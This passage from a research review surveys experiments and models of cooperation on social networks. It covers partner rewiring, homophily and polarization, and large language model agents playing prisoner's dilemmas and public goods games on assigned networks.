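In the mixed groups, prosocial people gained about half a link each by the end and egoists lost about a third of a link, so some sorting occurred. But being able to change partners also raised cooperation in the all-prosocial groups, which had no egoists to exclude. Cycles in which one defection provoked another were 75% less likely among prosocial people when those people could change partners.

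Melamed and colleagues conclude that changing partners raises cooperation only among prosocial people, but their evidence that it doesn't do so among egoists is weak. The estimated effect on egoists was roughly two-thirds as large as the effect on prosocial people, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The design also gave egoists little reason to become more cooperative, because new partners knew nothing about their past behaviour and former partners could not take them back. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) also found more cooperation when people could break links, which they did mainly with defectors. As in Melamed's experiment, people played a separate game with each partner.

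### When people keep defecting partners

Cooperators do not always exclude defectors, even when they can. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, only 10% of link changes were deletions. A cooperator earned 4 points from a cooperating partner and lost 1 to a defecting partner, so using one of a limited number of changes to add a cooperator was worth more than using it to drop a defector. In some groups nearly everyone became linked to everyone else, leaving hardly anyone to add. Even then, cooperators who met a few defectors in later rounds started defecting instead of cutting the links.

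Wang and colleagues then raised a cooperator's loss from a defecting partner to 5 points and made two defectors lose 1 point each instead of gaining 1. With these payoffs, cooperators did cut links to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. Whether people punish defectors by dropping them therefore depends on how much they lose by keeping them.

### Defectors who find new partners

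Defectors who lose a partner can look for another. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) tested nine rates of rewiring with 1,529 people in 90 groups, using almost the same design as Rand and colleagues but with 15 rounds. About 65% of people cooperated at first, and cooperation held up best when the computer picked 70% of pairs each round for possible rewiring.

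At a rate of 30%, people initially accepted almost any partner, and new links between cooperators and defectors outnumbered those that people cut. At rates between 70% and 90%, cooperators cut these links faster than defectors could form new ones. At 100%, defectors kept reconnecting to cooperators. The cooperators could not cut all these links and began to defect too. Some people defected throughout, no matter how many partners they lost.

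Cooperation declined when the rate of opportunities to change partners was 30%, whereas it held steady at that rate in Rand and colleagues' experiment. Rand's games were much shorter on average, so a slow decline may not have had time to show. The decline at the highest rate may also depend on the rules, because defectors could link to cooperators without their consent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where both players had to agree to a link, more opportunities to change partners kept raising cooperation, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

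### Information and links that cost something

Being able to refuse a partner protects cooperators only if they know how that partner behaves. In *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014), students in Lausanne could learn whether a potential partner was currently cooperating for free, for 4 points or for 8 points. Four points was about half of what a cooperator gained from a cooperating partner, and 8 points was almost all of it. Each player started with four partners, and just under half of the players cooperated at first.

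| Price of information | Cooperation in the last round | Partners per person at the end | Cooperators' checks on potential partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | about 80% | about 6 | 95% |
| 4 points | 55% | about 5 | just under 80% |
| 8 points | 35% | fewer than 4 | about 60% |

Fewer checks made it easier for defectors to find partners, which weakened the incentive to cooperate. At the price of 4 points, some groups ended up mostly cooperating and others mostly defecting, so the 55% describes neither outcome well. Twelve runs across the three prices are too few to show how often each outcome would occur.

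Players may also have to pay for each link. In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016), each link was a gift that cost the giver one token per round and gave the recipient two. People started with no links and could add or remove up to two per round. By the end, they were giving to an average of 62% of the others when they could not see who gave to them, and 69% when they could. People who gave to few others also received from few. A dense network formed despite the cost, but each gift was worth twice its cost, and people could stop giving to one person without hurting anyone else. Most of the links people removed were to others who were earning more than they were, so they did not withdraw gifts only from the ungenerous.

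Moving away from defectors can do less to promote cooperation than cutting links to them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with empty squares they could move to. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

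## Sorting by similarity and the split into camps

When cooperators cut their links to defectors, they sort the population by behaviour, so that cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. People also sort themselves by language, religion or party. Sociologists call the tendency to link with similar people homophily. Both kinds of sorting create assortment, which means that agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. The two affect cooperation differently, because a partner who shares someone's language, religion or party may still defect.

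### How much sorting cooperation needs

Suppose agents play the donation game, and each spends a share r of its meetings with its own type, cooperator or defector. Its other meetings are with random members of the population, of whom a share x cooperate. A cooperator then earns b(r + (1 − r)x) − c per meeting, while a defector earns b(1 − r)x. The random meetings bring both the same benefit, so the difference is rb − c, and cooperation pays when

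rb > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation grows only if r is above 1/3. At r = 0.6, when one agent in ten cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.92 per meeting and a defector earns 0.12. When nine in ten cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.88 and a defector earns 1.08. Cooperators earn 0.8 more in both cases, so there is no tipping point. Whether cooperation grows or declines depends on r, whatever the starting share of cooperators.

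The condition has the same form as the rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 for help among relatives, where r stands for genetic relatedness. The network rule b/c > k also has this form, with 1/k in place of r. But the formula takes r as given, even when cooperators are so rare that they would have trouble finding one another. On a fixed network, assortment arises because strategies spread between neighbours. Partner choice can also produce it. In *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010) found that a lone cooperator's strategy took over more often when cooperators could replace defecting partners.

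### The same sorting applied to two camps

The population can also be split into two equal camps whose members cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders. A share r of each agent's meetings is set aside for its own camp. The rest are split evenly between the two camps, so (1 − r)/2 of all its meetings are with outsiders. If everyone cooperated with everyone, each agent would earn 2 per meeting.

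| r | Meetings across the divide | Earnings per meeting | Loss from the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Each agent gains less from ending the split when the camps are more separate. Suppose ending it takes a one-off effort that lowers each agent's payoff by 10, such as learning the other camp's language. An agent recovers this loss after 25 meetings at r = 0.6, but only after 100 at r = 0.9. Losses that occur only in meetings with outsiders, such as those from trusting an outsider who then defects, become rarer as r rises, so they do not make ending the split less attractive at higher r.

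Sorting by camp also doesn't stop members from exploiting their own side. At r = 0.6, a member who defects against everyone still has 80% of its meetings with its own cooperative camp and earns 2.4, while the other members earn 1.6. Satisfying rb > c doesn't prevent this, because the defector carries the same label as the rest of its camp and meets them as often as they meet each other.

### Helping those who look alike

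A well-known model seemed to show that labels could sustain cooperation on their own. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulated 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1 that had no effect on payoffs. In each generation, every agent met three others at random and donated to those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each agent then compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and, if the other's was higher, copied its tag and tolerance. Tags and tolerances also occasionally changed at random.

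Although agents remembered nothing and were unlikely to meet the same partner again, they donated in 73.6% of meetings over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each. In a typical run, the donation rate first fell from 67% to 43%, because agents with low tolerance received help from many others and gave to few. Small groups with similar tags and low tolerance then prospered, and one of them grew to 75–80% of the population.

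No such group lasted. Once nearly everyone had the same tag, low tolerance brought little advantage, and average tolerance drifted up from about 0.010 to 0.027. A newcomer with a similar tag and a very low tolerance could then receive donations from most members while giving almost nothing back. Its descendants shared its tag and helped one another, so they became the next dominant group while the old one died out. Donations dropped during each changeover and then recovered.

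The donation rate also depended on how often agents met, the cost of helping and the update rule. With two meetings per generation instead of three, the rate was only 4.3%. As the cost of helping rose, the rate stayed near 74% up to a cost of 0.3, then fell to 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6. With one meeting per generation, the rate was 49% under proportional imitation, compared with 2.1% under the original rule.

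Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, pointed out that agents in the model always had to help others with an identical tag, because tolerance could not fall below zero. Up to 97% of the population shared a tag. When they repeated the simulations but let tolerance fall just below zero, at which point an agent never donates to anyone, the donation rate fell to 1.48%.

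Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result and replied that the new version too often produced agents who never donate. When such agents appeared less often, cooperation returned, though how much depended on the number of meetings, how much donors lost by donating and the way agents learned. Both sides agree that defectors can invade any single tag group. Cooperation therefore depends on whether new groups of reliable cooperators form faster than defectors ruin the old ones. Cooperators still need to sort by behaviour, because tags work while agents with the same tag have inherited the same habit of helping, and stop working once a defector can carry the tag too. Using later models, Axelrod and others found that tags can help even when cheating is possible, provided that agents interact mainly with their neighbours.

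### Where the camps come from

Tag models show how groups replace one another, but not why different groups persist side by side. Robert Axelrod had addressed that question in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). He placed agents on a ten-by-ten grid and gave each a culture, a list of features such as language or dress, with one of several traits for each feature. At each step, a random agent picks a random neighbour. The two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match. If they interact, the agent copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ. For example, two agents who match on two of five features have a 40% chance of interacting, and if they do, they then match on three.

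Neighbours who are similar interact more, and interacting makes them more similar. Neighbours who have nothing in common never interact, so differences can persist, and the process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. With five features and five possible traits for each, Axelrod's grid usually ended with a single culture. With ten traits per feature it ended with about three cultural regions on average, and with fifteen, about twenty.

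The number of traits matters because neighbours are less likely to start out with something in common when each feature has more possible traits. With five features, two random neighbours share nothing 33% of the time if each feature has five possible traits, and 71% of the time if it has fifteen. Adding features has the opposite effect because it gives neighbours more chances to match. With ten features, even fifteen traits per feature produced few regions.

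In *Homophily, Cultural Drift, and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (2007), Damon Centola and colleagues let the links change as well. An agent that shares no traits with a neighbour drops the link and forms a new one with a random agent. The outcome again depends on the number of possible traits.

| Possible traits per feature | Fixed links | Links that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Few | one culture | one culture |
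| More | several cultures side by side | several cultures with no links between them |
| Very many | many small cultures | agents keep switching links and find no one similar |

Small random changes in traits affect the two versions differently. On a fixed grid, they eventually give neighbours from different cultures something in common, so the neighbours begin to interact and the regions gradually merge. If the groups have cut all links to one another, a chance match between two agents from different groups has no effect, because the two never meet. The freedom to change partners, which lets cooperators escape defectors, can therefore make a temporary division last. Agents in both models copy traits and receive no payoffs, so the models explain how groups separate but not whether their members cooperate.

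People may also sort into camps even when they only mean to judge behaviour. Princeton University's *Political polarization and its echo chambers* (2021) describes a model by Christopher Tokita, Andy Guess and Corina Tarnita in which users unfollow people whose news they consider untrustworthy. The three tested it with Twitter data. Users who react constantly to news from their preferred outlets end up in politically isolated networks, even if they do not know which party anyone else supports.

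### When everyone wants the same thing

Camps can block a joint project even when their members agree on what would be best. Vasconcelos, Constantino and colleagues (2021), in *Segregation and clustering of preferences erode socially beneficial coordination*, modeled an action that benefits people only if enough of them take it. Their example, in a summary for the University of Amsterdam, is buying an electric car, which is a poor choice for the first buyer because nobody has built charging stations yet. Everyone in the model prefers that most people act, but some value that outcome more than others do.

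Their model separates two features of a polarized society. People's preferences can differ, and the network can be segregated, so that people know only what those close to them intend to do. Differences in preferences were harmless or even helpful to coordination. Segregation made coordination less likely, mainly when people with similar preferences were clustered together, because each person's contacts were then unrepresentative of the whole population.

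A small example shows why. Each of ten people acts once the share of people acting among those they can see, themselves included, reaches their own threshold. The average threshold is 40% in every row of the table.

| Thresholds | Who sees whom | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 40% | everyone sees everyone | nobody |
| Two each at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | everyone sees everyone | all ten |
| The same | two groups, each with one person at every level | all ten |
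| The same | two groups, one eager (0, 0, 20, 20, 40%) and one cautious (40, 60, 60, 80, 80%) | the eager five |

When everyone has the same threshold, nobody goes first. When thresholds vary, the two people at 0% start, which brings in the two at 20%, and so on. Splitting the population into two groups does no harm if each group contains the full range of thresholds. But if the cautious people see only one another, they see nobody acting and conclude that the project has no support. If the project needs eight people to succeed, it then fails, and the five eager people's contributions are wasted.

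Vasconcelos and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 750 people in groups, randomly varying how much participants' valuations of the options differed and what participants knew about the others. The results supported the conclusion that polarization can prevent coordination even when everyone could gain from it. Because the experiment varied information, it is better evidence about the effects of what people know about distant others than about the effects of whom they interact with. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that showing people what the wider population intends may help more than persuading them that the action is worthwhile.

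Their finding that differences are harmless does not hold for every kind of difference. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses 100 agents who all prefer the same outcome but differ in their attitude to risk. Thirty choose the better option once about 2% of the population does, while the other 70 wait until about 88% do, so imitation stops at 30. Moving from this split to full coordination on the better option takes at least 58 mistaken choices, whereas 13 are enough to move back. The average payoff in the split is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 agents would earn if all chose the worse option and about half the 4 they would earn if all chose the better one. Differences help when agents' thresholds are spread out with no large gaps, as in the example above, but can do harm when the thresholds form two groups that are far apart.

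*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a platform whose users want to act in line with one another and respond correctly to the facts. In the model, hiding a minority's posts raises total welfare for some mixes of users, even though it leaves users with less information. Complete segregation also does not always produce the most disagreement overall, because it makes each group more uniform.

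### Debates between language models

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) tested how homophily affects agents that run on large language models (LLMs). They had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held a position on a seven-point scale, and the agents started in two groups, one strongly in favour and one strongly against. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated a random neighbour. An agent that accepted the neighbour's argument moved one step towards the neighbour's position, and one that rejected it moved one step away.

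The networks grew by preferential attachment, with newcomers favoring agents that already had many links, so some agents became hubs. Newcomers also weighted agents by group, giving their own group a weight of h, the homophily setting, and the other group a weight of 1 − h. At h = 0 they linked only to the other group, at 0.5 they ignored groups, and at 1 they linked only to their own.

The two models that Cau and colleagues used behaved very differently. When the groups were equal in size, agents running on Llama 3.2 moved quickly towards agreement if h was 0.25 or less, and more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75. At h = 1 several opinions remained. On every network, agents running on Gemma 3 hardly changed their opinions, so half stayed strongly in favour and half strongly against. In some runs, agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The table shows what happened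 when only ten of the 100 agents started in favour.

| Model | h = 0 | h = 0.25 to 0.75 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | favourable side prevails | unfavourable side prevails | unfavourable side prevails |
| Llama, told neighbours' opinions | favourable side prevails | favourable side prevails | unfavourable side prevails |
| Gemma | almost no change | almost no change | almost no change |
| Gemma, told neighbours' opinions | favourable side grows substantially | unfavourable side prevails | unfavourable side prevails |

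Homophily kept a minority view from spreading, as it did in the older models, but only when agents were willing to change their minds. Hubs may explain part of the result at h = 0. If every link joins the two groups, the ten minority agents have as many links in total as the other 90, so each has nine times as many partners on average. Each minority agent therefore had far more influence, as well as more contact with the other side. The minority also always held the positive view, and language models tend to accept positive statements more readily than negative ones.

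Cau and colleagues used one network for each homophily level, one topic and two small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, so the levels of h at which opinions shifted may not carry over to other settings. The experiment also measured opinions rather than cooperation, and agents who agree on a topic may still defect in a social dilemma. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that in another simulation with 100 LLM agents, a modest rise in initial homophily increased the share of interaction within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Showing agents more posts at a time also strengthened the separation.

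### Teams of language models

Rivalry between groups could make cooperation within them stronger. Charles Efferson and colleagues published a theory in 2024 that repeated interaction and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation among people only in combination. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea with six agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the models.

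In one version, every agent played every other and tried to maximize its own score. In another, the agents formed two teams of three, played only against the other team and tried to maximize their team's score. The combined version had the same teams, but agents played both teammates and rivals and tried to maximize both their own score and their team's. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three models. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

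| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates than with rivals. Cogito cooperated most when it played only rivals, and its answers to questions about the game suggest that it understood the rules and its opponents less well.

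The higher averages are weak evidence that competition promotes cooperation. Only the combined version paired teammates with each other, in six of its 15 matches. If Qwen3 agents had kept cooperating with rivals 23% of the time, cooperating with teammates 46% of the time would have raised the average to 32% (assuming matches of equal length). Agents with a team goal also face no dilemma with a teammate, because cooperating always raises the team's score. A pair of teammates earns their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does.

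Agents in the combined version also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they did not know whom they were facing. Phi-4's rate rose to 43%, from 29% in each of the simpler versions. The team goal could also explain this, since an unknown opponent in the combined version had a two-in-five chance of being a teammate. A version with shared team scores but no rival team would have helped separate the effect of competition from that of the instructions. The experiment does show how easily a label and a goal can make agents treat insiders and outsiders differently, which matters for developers who divide agents into teams.

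### How much separation is too much

The best argument for homophily is that it can help cooperation spread early on. Suppose one camp cooperates with everyone, the other defects, and agents cannot see how others behave. Sorting by camp then sorts by behaviour, and cooperators earn more than defectors as long as rb > c. Without sorting, cooperators would earn less, and their strategy would die out before anyone in the other camp had reason to copy it.

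Separation can also help people who follow different conventions. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* points out that mixed groups generally do worst when everyone needs to do the same thing, as in traffic. Drivers who keep left gain nothing from sharing a road with drivers who keep right, though if they had to share one, both would gain from a single rule.

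The argument weakens once the other camp has also learned to cooperate. If both camps still treat outsiders as defectors, the sorting that protected the first cooperators now keeps the camps from gaining by cooperating with each other. Protecting cooperators leaves less room for contact between the camps when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is low. When b/c is 3, r needs to be only just above 1/3, and about a third of meetings can still be between members of different camps if the two camps are equal in size. When b/c is 1.25, r must be above 0.8, which leaves less than 10% of meetings between the same two camps.

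Separation can also reinforce itself, as it does in two models that Princeton University describes. In one, by Alexander Stewart, Nolan McCarty and Joshua Plotkin, economic hardship causes conflict between groups, which reduces contact between them and worsens the hardship. In the other, by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues, extreme partisanship makes people less willing to learn from the other side, which strengthens fellowship within each camp and deepens the division. This did substantial damage only when people relied mainly on their social contacts and explored little on their own.

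People sometimes reach across a divide when they have a reason to. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2023) studied 244 six-person networks whose members were rewarded for agreeing on a colour but had conflicting incentives about which colour. When players controlled their own links, they tended to avoid connecting to people who already agreed with them, and the networks did not polarize. The reward in this task required consensus, so a divided group missed it, whereas two well-separated camps can each do nearly as well without the other.

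## Language-model agents on assigned networks

Several research teams have placed LLM agents on rings, lattices and scale-free networks, where earlier studies used simulated players or students. *NetworkGames* (2025) examines whether network structure affects these agents in the same way as simpler ones. In most of these experiments, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt changed cooperation more than the network did. The network had a larger effect when a program passed successful strategies from one agent to another.

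### What each agent sees

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the Aragón experiment with an LLM agent in place of each student. At the start, a program sent each agent a text with the payoffs, some worked examples and the goal of maximizing its own earnings. The text called cooperation "green" and defection "brown", so that the model was less likely to recognize the prisoner's dilemma. In later rounds, the agent received its own last choice and earnings and those of each neighbour, with earnings rescaled as they were for the students. It replied with a colour and a reason, and the program calculated the earnings and wrote the next text. The texts gave no information about the network beyond the agent's own neighbours.

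This procedure doesn't make agents copy each other. Suppose an agent on the lattice defects and earns 10 from its only cooperating neighbour. That neighbour earns 21 from three other cooperators, more than anyone else the agent can see. If the agent copies the highest earner, it switches to cooperation and the cluster of cooperators grows by one. An agent that maximises its own payoff would keep defecting, because cooperating would have earned it 7 instead of 10. An LLM might do either, or it might cooperate because the instructions mention that two players earn more if both choose green. Its weights stay the same throughout the game, so a profitable strategy spreads only if the text they read leads other agents to choose it.

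### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rings

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues. They used rings of 8 and 25 agents, with the same numbers of partners (2, 4 or 6) and benefit-to-cost ratios (2, 4 or 6). The prompts followed the instructions given to people but added an instruction to emulate a human. They ran each setting five times.

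The small ring was the most direct test of structure. When each person had two partners and the ratio was 6, people had kept cooperating with fixed partners, but cooperation had fallen when partners were shuffled. GPT-4 cooperated more with shuffled partners than with fixed ones. GPT-3.5 did not sustain cooperation on the fixed ring, and its agents fell into a two-round cycle that people had not shown.

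On the larger rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in all nine combinations. GPT-4 cooperated at high rates when it had two partners and the ratio was above 2, and much less when it had more partners. The GPT-4 results contradict Han and colleagues' own conclusion that neither model responded much to the ratio or the number of partners. GPT-4 may have cooperated less with more partners because an agent had to give up 10 points per partner to cooperate, which meant giving up 60 points at once with six partners, compared with 20 with two.

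Earnings are better evidence that network reciprocity was missing. Defectors earned more than cooperators with both models, even when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of partners. For cooperators to earn more, the share of cooperators among their partners must exceed the share among defectors' partners by at least 17 percentage points at a ratio of 6, and by more than 25 points at a ratio of 4. Cooperators evidently did not cluster enough for this, so GPT-4's cooperation on some rings did not come from the protection that clusters can give.

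Han and colleagues also tested how single agents reacted to four neighbours whose behaviour the researchers controlled. All four neighbours cooperated for five rounds, and then one, two or three of them began to defect. Claude and GPT-4 cooperated at high rates at first and almost stopped when three neighbours defected. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, cooperated only about half the time, even when all their neighbours cooperated. Some 2024 models could therefore respond to their neighbours, but this did not produce lasting clusters of cooperators on the rings.

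### Nine models in the Aragón experiment

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the lattice:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters
- versions of both that other developers had altered to weaken their alignment training
- Llama 4
- DeepSeek LLM with 7 and 67 billion parameters
- SmolLM2
- Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters

The models cooperated at markedly different rates with the same payoffs and network. Qwen3 cooperated most, and the altered versions of Llama 3.1 behaved differently from the originals. If an agent failed ten times to give a readable answer, the program recorded its choice as cooperation. This never happened with Llama 4, but it could have raised weaker models' cooperation rates.

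Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for most of the remaining tests. The table compares it with the students. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | Students' average | Llama 4's average | Students' spread | Llama 4's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed partners | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
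| Heterogeneous, fixed partners | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, shuffled partners | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Heterogeneous, shuffled partners | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

With fixed partners, Llama 4's average cooperation on the lattice and the heterogeneous network differed by only 2.3 points. Like the students, it showed no sign of the large benefit that hubs bring in simulations. Keeping partners fixed did not consistently raise cooperation either, since shuffling them lowered it by about five points on the lattice but raised it by about five on the heterogeneous network.

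With shuffled partners, the gap between the two networks grew to 12 points. Every agent ran on the same model, whereas a gap among the students could reflect differences between the two groups of people. One possible cause is the number of neighbours listed in the prompt, which was always 4 on the lattice and ranged from 2 to 16 on the other network.

The similar averages are weak evidence that Llama 4 behaves like people, because the researchers chose the model for that similarity. Its agents also differed from one another much less than the students did, except on the fixed heterogeneous network. Even on that network, agents that each cooperated at random with the students' average probability would have matched the students' distribution of individual cooperation rates more closely than Llama 4 did.

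The agents also reached their averages by different rules from the students. Llama 4 often responded more steeply than the students to the share of cooperating neighbours. On the lattice, after its agents had cooperated, their chance of cooperating again differed from the students' by about 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, its agents became more likely to cooperate when more neighbours cooperated, whereas the students became less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some of the fluctuations more humanlike but did not remove these differences.

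Falsely telling agents in the prompt that their neighbours were human changed their behaviour substantially, while telling them that they were high-school students or giving them a gender made little difference. The original participants knew they were playing with people, so telling agents the same makes the comparison between them fairer. However, the results may not apply to agents that know their partners are other programs.

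### Eight agents that can change partners

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on networks whose links could change. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. A cooperator paid 5 cents per partner and each partner received 10 cents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2. After each round, agents could keep or drop a partner, or add a new one, from candidates chosen at random.

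The table shows how often agents cooperated. The first figure in each cell is for groups that mixed all four models, and the second is for groups with only one model.

| Model | Small-world start | Scale-free start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3 | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 87% / 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% / 19% | 53% / 47% | 81% / 76% |
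| Phi-3 | 28% / 32% | 31% / 40% | 37% / 43% |

Gemma 3's cooperation rate was nearly twice as high on the random network as on the small-world network in mixed groups, and four times as high in groups containing only Gemma 3. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the increase to the random structure, but the networks also differed in how many links they had. In the mixed groups, agents started with an average of 6.25 partners on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free network and 2.5 on the random network. With eight agents, each could have at most seven partners, so the small-world network was almost fully connected. Eight agents are also too few to form the large hubs of a scale-free network.

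More partners made cooperation more expensive, and agents that could not afford it had to defect. A cooperator with six defecting partners pays 30 cents a round, so its dollar lasts three rounds, compared with ten rounds for a cooperator with two defecting partners. The results therefore do not separate the effect of a network's shape from the effect of its density. To compare shapes fairly, all three networks would need the same number of links.

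The prompt also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions and 93% when told to maximize society's wealth. When told to maximize their own wealth, they cooperated 89% of the time, although defecting always earns more in a single round. Partners could drop defectors, so cooperating may have earned more in the long run, but the experiment does not show whether the models took this into account.

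### When successful strategies are copied

The imitation models assume that profitable strategies become more common. Experimenters can build this assumption into a population of LLM agents by giving each agent a written strategy and having a program copy the successful ones. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, did this with 50 GPT-4o agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on several networks. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which a program copied and randomly altered over 100 generations.

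Cooperation survived on every network and in every language. It was highest on scale-free networks, as in Santos and Pacheco's simulations. It fluctuated widely on the star and on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other. Agents that cooperated more also did better on most networks, but not on these two.

A plausible theoretical reason is that, under weak selection, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation on either network. This follows from the exact formula, because cooperators on these networks cannot have more cooperative partners than their rivals.

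The language of the strategies also changed the outcome, even though the agents ran on the same model. Populations with French strategies were the most unstable, those with Hindi strategies drifted towards defection, and those with English strategies kept a balanced mix.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) also passed on the strategies of high earners, but paired agents at random. Its GPT-4o populations ended in mutual defection. Cooperation survived even on the complete network of the 2026 study, so network structure may not explain the difference. Repeated play with the same partner could explain it, since a player can then answer defection with defection.

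*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) mainly varied how agents updated their tendency to cooperate. Forty agents played a prisoner's dilemma on small-world, scale-free and random networks. In the full version, an agent's tendency to cooperate changed in response to its neighbours' earnings, its own earnings and advice from an LLM. In a second version, only the LLM's reasoning changed it.

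After 30 of the 50 steps, the program forced 15% of agents to defect. The full version reached a peak of 80% cooperation and recovered within eight steps. It kept adapting in nine of ten repetitions. The version without imitation levelled off at 55%, did not react to the forced defections, and settled into a fixed state in all ten repetitions.

This is good evidence that the update rule matters, but it does not show that LLM agents would imitate successful neighbours on their own, because the experimenters wrote the response to earnings into the full version. The full version also had a tipping point at an average initial tendency to cooperate of about 35%. Populations that started below it ended with little cooperation, and those that started above it ended with much more.

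Cooperation was highest on small-world networks in this study, but on scale-free networks in the GPT-4o study. Earnings were most unequal on scale-free networks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.24 on small-world networks (0 means that everyone earns the same). Agents in the two studies changed their behaviour in different ways, so the ranking of networks can differ even among experiments that include imitation.

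In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents played a dilemma with punishment, and their choices always matched their written strategies. A program then spread the strategies by imitation, and the effect of raising the cost of punishment agreed with an earlier mathematical model. Agents that follow their strategies this faithfully behave much like the simple players they replace, so the LLM may contribute little when a program does the copying.

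### Seeing others without seeing their earnings

In most experiments, agents play with the same neighbours whose behaviour they see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) separated whom an agent plays with from whom it observes. Ten agents running on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model all played together for 20 rounds. Each received an anonymous summary of the previous round, and the researchers added links that let an agent see what particular others had done.

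In a public goods game, the group earned most when agents had no links that let them see one another's choices. Agents who saw these choices mainly copied low contributions. The researchers then arranged 40 links in four ways and ran each arrangement 12 times per game. In the three games with free riding or crowding, a network of two tightly connected groups joined by a bridge did worst, earning 13–33% less than the best arrangement. A network with hubs tended to do best. The arrangement made almost no difference in games where individual and collective interests largely agreed.

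Separate groups can protect cooperators among imitators, but in this experiment each group seemed to lock in its own bad habits. Ilami and Heydari explain that network reciprocity requires a process that favours successful strategies, which their agents lacked. The design made such selection especially unlikely, because agents could see what their neighbours contributed but never what they earned. The experiment used one small model and ten agents, so its ranking of the four networks may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that the information in a prompt can determine which behaviour spreads.

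### Newer models

The models named in these network experiments, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 4 and Qwen3, date from 2022 to spring 2025. Newer models have played similar dilemmas without an assigned network, and the results suggest several ways they might behave on one.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect when they play a dilemma only once, whether or not they reason at length before answering. Repeating the game can change this. In Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote complete strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. The prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, and a simulation let the higher-scoring types spread through a population of 12.

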